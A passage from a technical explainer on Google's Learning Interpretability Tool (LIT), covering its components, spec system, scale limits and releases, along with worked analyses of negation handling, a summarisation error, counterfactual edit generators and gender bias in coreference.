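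Although the server is called "stateless", it keeps predictions and newly created examples in memory, and a developer can choose to save the cache to disk, according to Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the developer retrains the model without deleting the old cache, LIT may display the previous model's predictions. The default server also has no access controls, so anyone with the address can read the loaded data and query the models. A team working with private text has to add its own protection.

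### Five kinds of component

The back end has five kinds of component:

- A **dataset** is a list of examples with a description of their fields.
- A **model** is a function that takes examples and returns predictions. It can be one neural network or a pipeline of several programs.
- An **interpreter** takes a model and some examples and returns an analysis, such as a salience map.
- A **generator** takes examples and returns new ones, for instance with one word replaced.
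- A **metric** compares predictions with correct answers and returns a score for the whole set.

In the 2020 design, generators and metrics were both special cases of interpreters. A generator was an interpreter whose output had the same form as the model's input, so LIT could run the model on that output directly. Version 1.0 made metrics a separate category.

Every component is an ordinary Python class that also works without the server. A developer who notices something in the browser can run the same LIME code from a script, over as many examples as time allows. According to Google PAIR's *LIT Python API*, LIT automatically checks that components are compatible when it starts the server, but not when a developer calls them from a script or notebook. The guide recommends running the checks by hand in that case.

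### The spec system: an entailment example

Models vary in what they take in and return. Some take two texts, some return several kinds of output at once, and some also return gradients or attention weights. Tenney and colleagues therefore designed LIT so that each dataset and model provides a spec, a short description of its own fields. This lets one tool handle different tasks without a separate version for each. Each field has a semantic type, which records what the value is for as well as how the computer stores it.

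Their example is textual entailment. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, includes the premise "Buffet and a la carte available" and the hypothesis "It has a buffet". The correct label is entailment, and the genre is travel. The specs look like this:

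| Declared by | Field | Semantic type | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | premise | text | |
| Dataset | hypothesis | text | |
| Dataset | label | category | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| Dataset | genre | category | open set of values |
| Model, as input | premise | text | |
| Model, as input | hypothesis | text | |
| Model, as output | probas | class probabilities | same three classes, in order; parent = label |

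LIT first checks whether the model and dataset are compatible, meaning that the dataset's spec includes every field the model requires. This spec includes both premise and hypothesis, so the model can run on the dataset, and the extra fields do not affect compatibility. If another dataset used different names for the required fields, the developer could rename them with one command.

The model then returns the probabilities 0.967, 0.024 and 0.009 for the buffet example. Other components need the output spec to interpret these numbers. The spec lists the classes in order, so LIT can match the first number to entailment.

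The metrics component for classifiers searches the model's output spec for any field of the class-probability type. It finds "probas", whose parent attribute names "label" as the field that holds the correct answer. The component looks up "label" in the dataset, finds that it is also entailment, and counts the prediction as correct. Repeating this for every example gives the accuracy. The component has no code specific to entailment, and it would also work for a sentiment classifier with two classes. If the model returned a numerical score, a different metrics component would detect that type and calculate the average squared error.

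The display modules run similar checks. The module that shows a classifier's predictions needs only class probabilities. The confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class received each predicted class, can use them too. The genre field lets a user break accuracy down by genre, even though the model never receives that field. The embedding plot does not appear because this model does not return embeddings.

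Semantic types also help prevent edits to the wrong fields. All four dataset fields are strings, but a generator may paraphrase only the premise and hypothesis. LIT has another type for strings such as identification codes, and text-editing components skip fields of that type.

But a spec describes only the form of the data. If a developer listed the three classes in the wrong order, with contradiction first and entailment last, LIT would show a 96.7% probability for contradiction and count a correct answer as an error. The compatibility check and LIT's optional validation step would both still pass. The validation step compares the actual values with their declared types on the first example, a 5% sample or the full dataset, and the order of the probabilities doesn't affect their type. It is sensible to compare the accuracy in LIT with a figure from the model's original evaluation before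 studying any errors.

### One selection through the linked views

The main benefit of shared selection is that a user can move between a group of examples and a single sentence without reloading anything. If the entailment model also returns an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each pair of sentences, the embedding projector reduces these embeddings to three dimensions and plots each pair as a point. In one of Tenney and colleagues' screenshots, a BERT model's embeddings of MultiNLI pairs form three clusters, coloured by true label. A user might notice points whose colour differs from the rest of their cluster and draw a loop around them.

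The projector passes those points to the selection service, and they become the current selection. The data table highlights their rows, and the metrics table adds their scores next to the scores for the whole dataset. If the user ticks "genre", the metrics table splits the selected pairs by genre. The user can also name the selection and save it as a slice.

Some modules can show only one example at a time, so Google PAIR's *UI Guide* distinguishes the current selection from the primary selection, a single example within it. The primary selection is the first example by default, and the user can step through the others with arrow buttons. The salience maps, the model's prediction and the editing panel all use the primary selection. LIME has to run the model many times, so the user can switch off automatic calculation and request a map only when needed.

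To update its display, a module sends a request to the server and waits for the result. A user who steps quickly through the examples may trigger several requests before the first result arrives, so the module discards a result if it has since sent a newer request. Otherwise, it could show one sentence's scores under another sentence.

Next, the user might change "It has a buffet" to "It has no buffet". LIT saves the edit as a new example. It can then pin the original as a reference, and many modules split to show both predictions or salience maps side by side. LIT also records the new example's source and lists the new example directly below it in the data table.

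The edited hypothesis now contradicts the premise, but the label remains "entailment" unless the user changes it too. With the old label, a model's correct prediction of "contradiction" would be marked wrong and lower the accuracy figure. The guide warns of a similar problem with generators, using the example of a film review in which "good" becomes "terrible".

A generator can apply one change to every selected example, much like a rewrite rule in Errudite. The word replacer takes an instruction such as "great -> terrible" and creates an edited copy of each example that contains the first word. The user can then select all the copies at once and compare their scores with those of the originals, on the same page where they first noticed a pattern.

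LIT's slices are harder to reproduce than Errudite's written conditions. A saved slice in LIT is a set of examples, and the reason for choosing them may not be recorded, especially if the user selected them by drawing a loop by hand. The data table can search by text, pattern or numeric range, but not by a condition like "the passage has more names than the answer does". A developer who needs such a condition can calculate it in Python and add it to the dataset as an extra field, which LIT will treat like any other field, such as genre.

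### What independence from frameworks costs

LIT never looks inside a model itself. The developer writes a wrapper, a small Python class that runs the model and returns its results in the declared form. A complete wrapper for the MultiNLI dataset takes about 20 lines. A model's wrapper can be just as simple if it returns only predictions, but each method that depends on the model's internals requires more from it. Google PAIR's *Components and Features* sets out the requirements:

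| Method | What the model's wrapper must provide |
|---|---|
| LIME | predictions only |
| Gradient norm | the tokens, and a gradient for each |
| Gradient times input | the above, and each token's embedding |
| Integrated gradients | the above, a field naming the class to explain, and a way to accept altered embeddings as input |
| Attention display | the tokens, and the attention weights for each layer |
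| Embedding projector | one embedding for each whole example |

Integrated gradients is the hardest of the attribution methods to support. The points between its baseline and the real input are numbers that do not correspond to any words, so LIT cannot pass them in as text. The wrapper must let LIT skip the text processing and feed the numbers directly into the model. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and mention AllenNLP Interpret and Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, as tools with deeper access to the models they support.

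LIT lets the user choose a class and passes that choice to the wrapper, which must also calculate the gradient for that class. In LIT's sentiment example, the review is "this movie was terrible!" and class 0 is negative. The gradient for class 0 helps to explain the negative prediction, while the gradient for class 1 shows what would push the model towards a positive one. If the wrapper ignores the choice and always returns the gradient for the predicted class, the salience map will be correctly formatted but will describe the wrong class whenever the user chooses a different one. As with the order of the classes, a type check would not catch this mistake.

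Developers who use common models can avoid much of this work. LIT includes wrappers for models built with Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library, and these wrappers support integrated gradients and several other methods. The work falls mainly on people with unusual or in-house models, who also benefit most from a framework-agnostic tool.

A developer who cannot run the model can load a file of saved predictions instead. LIT treats the file as a model and can still display metrics and slices, but the developer cannot use LIME or any counterfactual edits, because both require running the model on new text.

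Extending the front end is harder than extending the back end. A new metric or generator is a Python class with one or two main methods, whereas a new front-end module requires writing TypeScript and rebuilding the web page. PAIR describes its support for custom modules as "best effort" and the interface for them as less mature than the Python one. A researcher with a new attribution method can usually avoid writing a module by returning scores in a form that the existing salience module can display.

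### Limits on scale

In 2020, the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. Version 0.5, released in December 2022, improved performance on datasets of up to 100,000 examples. PAIR's current guidance is 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the server and the user's computer.

Part of the limit comes from the linked views, which need predictions for the entire dataset when the page loads because the user might sort, plot or select any of it. If a model takes a twentieth of a second per example, 100,000 predictions take about 83 minutes. A "warm start" option makes these predictions before the server opens, but they take just as long. The browser also has to draw every point, and plots with more than a few thousand points can become slow on older machines. Memory is another constraint, because LIT keeps its models loaded so that they can respond to new inputs. Larger models can run on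 a separate server, with only a thin wrapper inside LIT.

For bigger datasets, PAIR suggests loading a sample. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If a property occurs in one example in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such examples. If the model got eight of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that slice would run from about 49% to 94%. A sample of 100,000 would contain about a hundred, and 80 correct answers would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%. For a slice this rare, it makes more sense to filter the full dataset with a script, then load all the matching examples along with a random sample for comparison.

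### Releases from 2020 to 2024

LIT version 0.3, released in April 2021, let users open the interface inside a Python notebook. Version 0.4, released in November 2021, added early support for images and tables. According to Google PAIR's *Releases*, it also added generators that look for the smallest change that flips a prediction, and controls for setting classification thresholds under different fairness constraints.

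The same version introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Instead of scoring the words of one input, TCAV estimates how a broader concept, such as acting, influences a model's predictions for a whole class. PAIR demonstrates it on film reviews, in these steps:

1. The user searches for reviews that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress" and saves them as a slice.
2. LIT takes the model's embeddings of these reviews and of a random set of other reviews, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups.
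3. The classifier yields a direction v, which points from the random reviews towards the acting reviews.
4. For each review in a class, such as positive sentiment, LIT checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class. With g as the gradient of that score with respect to the review's embedding, the score rises if g · v is greater than zero.

The TCAV score is the share of reviews in the class for which this happens:

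TCAV score = (number of reviews in the class with g · v > 0) ÷ (number of reviews in the class)

In the demonstration, the acting concept has a score of about 0.9 for positive sentiment, well above the baseline from random concepts. PAIR interprets this to mean that the concept positively influences positive predictions.

Any set of examples produces some direction, even a meaningless one, so LIT includes a significance test. It repeats the procedure 15 times with the acting slice and different random reviews, and 15 times with random reviews on both sides. If a t-test finds no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p > 0.05), LIT shows a warning in place of the result. This removes many accidental findings, but the first 15 runs all use the same acting reviews, so they do not show whether other reviews about acting would give a similar direction. The test also does not establish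 that the direction represents acting. Reviews that mention actors may also be longer or discuss more serious films, and the classifier could separate the groups on that basis. A user could check this by having LIT replace the random reviews with a slice of reviews that match the acting slice in length and genre but do not mention acting.

Version 0.5 changed the tool's name from the Language Interpretability Tool to the Learning Interpretability Tool, to reflect its support for images and tables. It also added SHAP scores for tabular data. PAIR now presents LIT as a possible, more extensible replacement for the What-If Tool. Version 1.0, released in September 2023, reorganised the Python interface and the page layout, and added a menu for choosing which class a salience map explains. Some of these changes broke compatibility, so developers had to update wrappers written for earlier versions.

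Later releases concentrated on large language models. Version 1.1 added Sequence Salience, which scores the words of a prompt by their influence on a chosen part of the model's response. Version 1.3 made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service. Mullins (2024) explains in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* that users could host an open model there and get both text and salience scores from it. They could also connect to Gemini, Google's commercial model, but only to generate text. A connection that returns only text provides no gradients for a salience map, as the table of requirements shows.

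LIT version 1.3.1 came out on 20 December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). The official download page, Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still listed it as the newest version in November 2026. That page describes LIT as "under active development by a small team", but Tenney and colleagues used the same words in 2020, so the phrase is little evidence of recent work. However, Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* still recommended LIT for investigating prompts in April 2026.

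LIT is still usable, but its age may cause compatibility problems. Version 1.3.1 requires a version of NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays, earlier than 2.0. Anyone whose model depends on NumPy 2.0 or later will need to run the model separately and connect LIT to it as a remote server.

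## Two error analyses in LIT: negation and a faulty summary

Tenney and colleagues demonstrate LIT with short sessions that each start from a question about one model. In one, they check whether a sentiment classifier handles negation. In another, they look for what caused an error in a machine-written summary. A developer with a similar model can repeat both analyses and add further tests.

### Does the classifier handle "not"?

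The classifier is a BERT model, and the data are the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The session has four steps:

1. Search the data table for "not" and select the results. There are 56.
2. Read the accuracy for this selection in the metrics table. The model gets all 56 right.
3. Open the salience maps for one of them. For the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the maps highlight "not" and "ultimate".
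4. Edit the sentence and rerun the model. Deleting "not" gives a strongly positive prediction. Changing "ultimate" to "worst" gives a mildly positive one.

A model that gets all 56 examples right could still have a fair number of errors on other sentences. If it gets a share p of all such sentences wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 56 is (1 − p)⁵⁶. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/56), or about 5.2%. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is therefore below about 5%, but it could easily be 3% or 4%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 examples without an error. The calculation assumes that the 56 sentences are a random sample of those the model will meet, so it does not cover tweets or product complaints.

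The score does suggest that "not" causes this model no special trouble. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that another BERT classifier scored about 92% on SST. At that rate, 56 correct answers in a row would occur only about 1% of the time.

But if most reviews containing "not" are negative, a classifier could get these sentences right just by treating "not" as a sign of a negative review. Splitting the slice by true label would help to test this, because such a model should fail on the positive reviews. There might be very few of those, however. If there were ten and the model got them all right, its true error rate on positive reviews could still be as high as 26%.

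The edits are better evidence on this point:

| | With "not" | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "ultimate" | negative | strongly positive |
| "worst" | mildly positive | not reported |

The model scored "not the worst" higher than "not the ultimate". If "not" always lowered the score by a fixed amount, "not the worst" should score lower, since "worst" is the more negative word. The argument still lacks a score for a fourth sentence, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie". If that score were strongly negative, it would show that "not" lowers the score next to "ultimate" but raises it next to "worst", which a fixed effect cannot do.

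Even a complete table would cover only one sentence and one construction. "Not the worst" is also faint praise, and people might disagree about whether it is positive at all. To find out how the model handles negation in general, a developer could add several tests:

- Make slices for "n't", "never", "no one", "hardly" and "fails to", which a search for "not" would miss.
- Make a slice in which several words separate "not" from what it negates, as in "not a film that anyone would call great".
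- Delete "not" from all 56 sentences and ask someone to label the results. Some labels should stay the same, because "not only funny but moving" was positive to begin with.
- Insert "not" into sentences that lack it, and insert a neutral word such as "also" into the same sentences as a control.

A classifier can handle one form of negation and miss another. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) give the example "It is great for kids". Their classifier correctly changed its prediction to negative for "not great for kids", but still predicted positive for "great for no one".

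They also had crowdworkers label automatically edited SST sentences, and kept those whose true label had changed. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was right on 93.8% of the originals but only 84.9% of the edited versions. It classified both an original and its edited version correctly 76.1% of the time. Not all of these edits were negations, but the results show that a classifier can score well on the original sentences and still make many more errors on edited ones.

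Results for negation may also differ between tasks. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT models trained on the entailment dataset MultiNLI. When they removed negation from the hypothesis without changing the true label, the models became less likely to predict a contradiction. The models had learned to use negation as a shortcut for predicting contradiction, although a negated hypothesis can also follow from the premise.

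A session can also start from an error. In a demonstration on SST, Wexler and Tenney show a misclassified review in which the word "laughable" seems to have raised the positive score. A developer could replace the word in that review, then insert it into other negative reviews to see whether their positive scores rise too. Inserting it helps because few reviews are likely to contain the word already.

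### Tracing an error in a summary

The second session uses T5, a sequence model from Google, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It loosely follows the approach of Seq2Seq-Vis. The steps are:

1. Open the scalar plot of ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases each summary shares with one written by a person. Select an example with a middling score.
2. Read the output. It contains the phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", about the English cricketer.
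3. Open the language modelling module, which shows the probability of each token given the text before it. The model gave "by" a probability of 28.7%.
4. Run the similarity searcher. It takes an embedding from T5's decoder, the part that writes the output, and uses a ready-made index to find the training examples with the closest embeddings.
5. Count words in the 25 examples it returns. "Captain" occurs 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times.

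Tenney and colleagues take the counts as evidence of "a strong prior toward our erroneous phrase". The hypothesis is reasonable, but they don't test it in any of the steps.

ROUGE is useful for finding flawed but readable summaries, though less so for finding factual errors, because a summary with one wrong name can share almost all its words with the correct version.

The probability of "by" is also hard to interpret on its own. Other tokens share the remaining 71.3%, and a close runner-up would mean the model nearly wrote something else. The grammatical mistake is "replaces", since "replaced as captain by" is normal English. The user should therefore also compare the probabilities of "replaces" and "replaced" at that position. If the summary names the wrong successor, the tokens after "by" matter more.

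The word counts need a baseline, because the searcher looks for training examples similar to a passage about a cricket captain and would probably return articles about captains whether or not they had caused the error. A user could get a baseline by running the same search on a correct summary of another cricket story. If "captain" and "former" were just as common in those results, the counts would not explain why this summary went wrong. The three cases of "replaced by" might help explain the word "by", but they favour the correct form of the verb.

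Even a strong pattern in the training data may have no effect on a model. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high for pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis as for other pairs. Yet when they edited the pattern out, neither BERT nor RoBERTa changed its predictions as it would have if it relied on the pattern.

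To test the hypothesis directly, a developer could remove the 25 neighbours, retrain T5 from the same starting point, and check whether the faulty phrase became less likely. Removing 25 random sports articles instead would provide a control, and each version would need several training runs because results vary by chance. If the phrase remained just as likely, the neighbours might still have contributed, since many other articles mention captains and T5 had already learned from a large collection of web text. Removing every article with the phrase "former captain" would be a stronger test.

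An edit takes much less work, but it tests a different cause, which is that T5 may have copied "former captain" from the article. If the phrase appears there, the user can change it to "team-mate" and generate the summary again. If "former captain" disappears from the summary, the article probably supplied it. If it remains, the training data become a more likely source, though the edit can't identify which examples were responsible. As in Seq2Seq-Vis, a developer could also force the model to write "replaced" and see whether the rest of the sentence changes.

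### Edits by rule and by translation

The further tests for negation would require hundreds of edited sentences. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of four to five minutes to write each one by hand, so rewriting all 56 sentences once would take about four hours. Generators edit sentences automatically, but their output can be ungrammatical or change the true label without the user noticing.

As in the buffet example, a changed prediction may be correct because the edit also changed the true label. If an edit changes only the prediction or only the true label, the model is wrong about either the original or the edited sentence.

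Word substitution is the simplest method, and works like a rewrite rule in Errudite. The rule "great -> terrible" usually turns praise into criticism, but it also turns "a great deal of charm" into "a terrible deal of charm", and "not great" into "not terrible", which is more favourable. LIT places the new examples in a staging area, where the user can correct their labels before adding them to the dataset.

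Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back again. The true label should stay the same, so the method suits invariance tests. However, "not the ultimate gangster movie" might come back as "not the last gangster movie", which is no longer a criticism. Sarcasm can also disappear. Such errors are easy to miss because the sentence still reads well, so the user should compare the two versions before blaming the model for a changed prediction.

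### HotFlip: estimating the best swap

HotFlip searches for the token swap that will do most damage to a prediction. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it mainly for changing single characters, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the formula for whole tokens. Let J be the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is:

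Change in J ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

Here xᵢ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others, so a swap changes two entries. In terms of embeddings, the same estimate is [e(b) − e(a)] · gᵢ, where e(a) and e(b) are the two tokens' embeddings and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position.

Suppose a positive review contains "good", with the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is (−2, 1). Replacing "good" with "fine", whose embedding is (0.8, 0.1), would change the loss by an estimated (−0.2)(−2) + (0.1)(1) = 0.5. For "dull", with the embedding (−0.5, 0.4), the estimate is (−1.5)(−2) + (0.4)(1) = 3.4. HotFlip would choose "dull", but that word makes the review negative, so a changed prediction would be correct.

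The method is fast because one run of the model and one gradient calculation estimate how every possible swap would change the loss. Testing each swap in a 20-token sentence, with a vocabulary of 30,000, would take about 600,000 runs. But the estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between two embeddings, so confirming a result requires rerunning the model. For edits with several swaps, HotFlip keeps a short list of the best candidates and recalculates the gradient after each swap.

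Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing characters rarely confused people. Readers named the topic with a median accuracy of 85.71% on news articles edited to fool a classifier, compared with 87.49% on unedited articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95% confidence.

Whole words were much harder to swap without changing the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left very common words such as "the" unchanged. Under these rules, they could make an SST classifier wrong on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. One was from a scathing review that called "Enigma" a good name for such an obscure film, and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the prediction. The new prediction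 is clearly wrong, because the review is just as negative as before. Without such rules, HotFlip finds many more swaps, but a person has to check whether each one changed the meaning.

### Searching for the smallest deletion

Another approach is to look for the fewest words whose removal changes the prediction. This is a special case of a definition used by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*:

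x′ = the input closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the model's prediction, and for deletions the distance from x is the number of words removed. A full search deletes each word on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. For a 20-word sentence, the first three steps take 20, 190 and 1,140 runs of the model, and trying all possible deletions takes over a million. A search can save time by trying the words with high attribution scores first, but if it stops at the first deletion that changes the prediction, it may miss a smaller one.

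Deleting "not" from the gangster-film review is enough to change the model's prediction. The resulting sentence is grammatical, but its true label has changed too, so the search has found a word the model uses correctly. Many other deletions leave ungrammatical sentences, and the prediction may change for that reason.

MiCE, a method described in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), fills many of the gaps. It hides part of the text and has a T5 model write replacements that suit a different label. It uses binary search to keep the edit small, hiding less text after a successful edit and more after a failure. Because the new words are meant to suit the other label, the true label will often change along with the prediction.

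### Polyjuice: varied edits from a language model

HotFlip and deletion search look only for edits that change the prediction. Polyjuice generates edits without using the model under test, so its edits also include ones that should have changed the prediction but did not, such as "great for no one".

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by training the text generator GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can choose one of eight edit types, including negation, insertion, deletion and change of quantity, and mark where the edit should go with a blank. Given "It is [blank] great for kids" and the negation type, Polyjuice filled in "not", while versions trained without the types filled in "also" or "fun and". A filter then removes any edit that GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original.

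Crowdworkers judged whether a native speaker was likely to have written the edits that remained after filtering. They accepted 78% of the film-review sentences, 76% of the questions and 86% of the sentences from SNLI, another entailment dataset. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) also reports that some outputs still contained placeholders such as "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

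The true label stayed the same in 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, so a user can't assume that an edit has the old label or its opposite. Polyjuice is not designed to produce either outcome. Wu and colleagues had people assign the labels, which they estimate took about 70% less effort than writing the edits from scratch.

### Edits by large language models

Newer generators prompt a large language model to make the edit, and the results usually read well. For *LIBERTy* (2026), 13 annotators rated how plausibly the same person could have written the edited text if one fact about them had been different, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5. But a fluent edit can fail to change the prediction, change too much of the text, or leave the true label unchanged.

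How often an edit changes the prediction depends heavily on the model that generates it. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to edit film reviews so that the models' own predictions would change. With a basic instruction, the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) succeeded on 3% of reviews, and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters succeeded on 94%.

Changing another model's prediction can be harder. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used three language models to edit texts so that BERT classifiers would change their predictions. A single instruction succeeded on 59–92% of film reviews, but on only 16–42% of news articles, where the edit had to change the predicted topic. When the language models received feedback after each failure and tried again, their best success rates rose to 98–100% for reviews and 80–98% for news.

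With Qwen3-32B, one of the models, the success rate for news rose from 16% to 98%, but the similarity between original and edited articles fell from 0.86 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Changing an article's topic may require rewriting most of it, and the user then can't tell which words mattered to the classifier.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off exactly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used descriptions with only a few varying facts, such as a person's age and education, and ran each model on every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its prediction. When they asked seven models to edit the descriptions so that their own income predictions would change, 97% of the edits worked on average. When they asked for the smallest possible edit, only 36% worked, because the models changed too little.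 The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the more capable ones were not consistently better.

Automatic checks can be badly wrong about whether an edit changes the true label. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues recruited 90 people to label edited texts. Llama3-70B had edited 45 SST sentences to reverse their sentiment, and people saw a reversal in 42% of them. The same model, used as a judge, classified about 86% as reversed. The human figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 57%, so the gap is too large to be chance. For news topics, however, most of the automatic judges found fewer label changes than people did. Some edited texts are hard to label, such as a story in which baseball players lose games "in the stock market", which could be sport or business.

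Language models also make unwanted changes. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) examined GPT-4's edits to informal messages that mix languages. The model often reversed the sentiment correctly but also replaced local shorthand with standard Swahili, so a new prediction might be due to the change of style. Human raters scored the clarity of the reversals at 0.79 out of 1, while a language model scored it at 0.98.

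*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) lists common failures that include returning the text unchanged and adding only a negation. Adding only a negation would be a particular problem for the SST session, because it would produce more sentences of the kind the classifier already handles well and few like "great for no one".

Checking each edit before accepting it can improve the results considerably. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove a chosen pattern from a text while keeping the true label. A short program checked that the pattern was gone, a model from another company checked the meaning, and GPT-4o tried again if either check failed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the true label.

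Even labels that are 94% accurate may not be accurate enough for a test like the one on negation. About three of the 56 edited sentences would have the wrong label, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would make about the same number of mistakes. A person would therefore need to check the labels before treating disagreements between them and the classifier's predictions as classifier errors.

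## Probing a coreference model for gender bias

In another LIT session, Tenney and colleagues test whether a model is worse at linking "she" than "he" to jobs that men mostly do. They use a ready-made set of examples that swap one pronoun for the other. If the rest of the sentence settles whom the pronoun refers to, the swap doesn't change the correct answer, so it is much easier to check than most automatic edits.

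The model performs coreference resolution: it identifies which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash", a reader links "she" to the customer, because customers pay. Software that extracts facts from documents also has to make these links, and a wrong link attaches a fact to the wrong person.

### The Winogender sentences

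The test sentences, known as Winogender schemas, come from Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence has an occupation, a second participant and a pronoun that refers to one of them. There are two templates for each of 60 occupations. Rudinger (2018), in *Winogender Schemas*, gives a pair for "nurse", both beginning "The nurse notified the patient that":

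| Ending | Correct referent |
|---|---|
| her / his / their shift would be ending in an hour | the nurse |
| her / his / their blood would be drawn in an hour | the patient |

Each template has a female, a male and a neutral version, and each version also appears with "someone" in place of the participant. That makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences.

Rudinger and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge every sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended answer. The majority was right on 718 of the 720 sentences, and the two exceptions both used "they". So if a model gives different answers for "he" and "she", at least one of those answers is wrong.

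### Slicing by occupation, pronoun and referent

The model in the session learned coreference from OntoNotes, a standard annotated collection of texts. For each sentence it returns two probabilities, one for the link between pronoun and occupation and one for the link between pronoun and participant. The analysis has four steps:

1. Compare the "he" and "she" versions of one sentence side by side. In PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference*, a tutorial on the same analysis, the model wrongly links "he" to the technician in the sentence about paying with cash.
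2. Open a plot of the share of women in each occupation, taken from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.
3. Select the occupations that are less than 25% female.
4. Split the model's accuracy on this selection by pronoun and by correct referent.

When the occupation was the right answer, the model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly and 37.5% of female ones. The tutorial gives 91% and 37% for the same slice and doesn't explain why its figures differ. It also gives an accuracy of about 63% on the whole dataset. Technicians are 40% female in these statistics, so the slice used to test the hypothesis doesn't include the sentence that suggested it.

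Splitting the results by correct referent matters because a model can get a high score without using the sentence's meaning. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four hypothetical models on male-dominated occupations.

| Model | "he", occupation correct | "she", occupation correct | "he", participant correct | "she", participant correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the context properly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
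| Always picks the occupation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the stereotype | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Handles "she" badly everywhere | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

A model like either of the last two could have produced the 83% and 37.5%. The participant columns would help to tell them apart, as would the same split for mostly female occupations, where a stereotype should favour "she".

Rudinger and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on three older systems. All three did worse when the correct answer went against the occupation's majority gender. The neural system's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 36.7% on female pronouns, but only from 49.2% to 46.7% on male pronouns.

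### How many sentences are in the slice?

Neither Tenney and colleagues nor PAIR says how many sentences these percentages are based on, but the dataset's design limits the possibilities. Every template has a male and a female version, so the two groups must be the same size. A rate of exactly 37.5% requires a multiple of eight, and the smallest that also allows 83% is 24, where 20 correct answers make 83% and 9 make 37.5%. The tutorial's figures also fit 24 if PAIR dropped the decimals, since 22 out of 24 is 91.7%. But 48 would fit just as well, so 24 is an inference. Anyone running the demonstration could check it by counting the selected rows.

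With 24 sentences per pronoun, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 93% for male pronouns and from 21% to 57% for female ones. The second interval includes 50%, the expected accuracy of guessing between the two candidates. So the gap looks real, but the model may be no worse than chance with "she".

### Treating a swap as a paired test

Those intervals treat the male and female sentences as separate samples, although they are the same sentences with one word changed. Most slices compare different sentences, so if the model did better on nurses than on mechanics, the cause might be the wording of the templates or how often each occupation appeared in the training data. Swapping only the pronoun holds both of these fixed.

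A swap also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. Rudinger and colleagues report both measures for their three systems:

| System | Male pronouns linked to the occupation | Female pronouns linked to the occupation | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 68% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 28% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 13% |

The statistical system has a gap of only eight points, yet changing the pronoun changed its answer in more than a quarter of pairs. (Some of these changes may not involve the occupation, because the systems could also link a pronoun to neither person.)

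McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse such pairs. It ignores the pairs in which both versions are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the "he" version is right, and c the number in which only the "she" version is right. If the pronoun made no difference, each of these b + c pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the two-sided p-value is

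p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] ÷ 2^(b + c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

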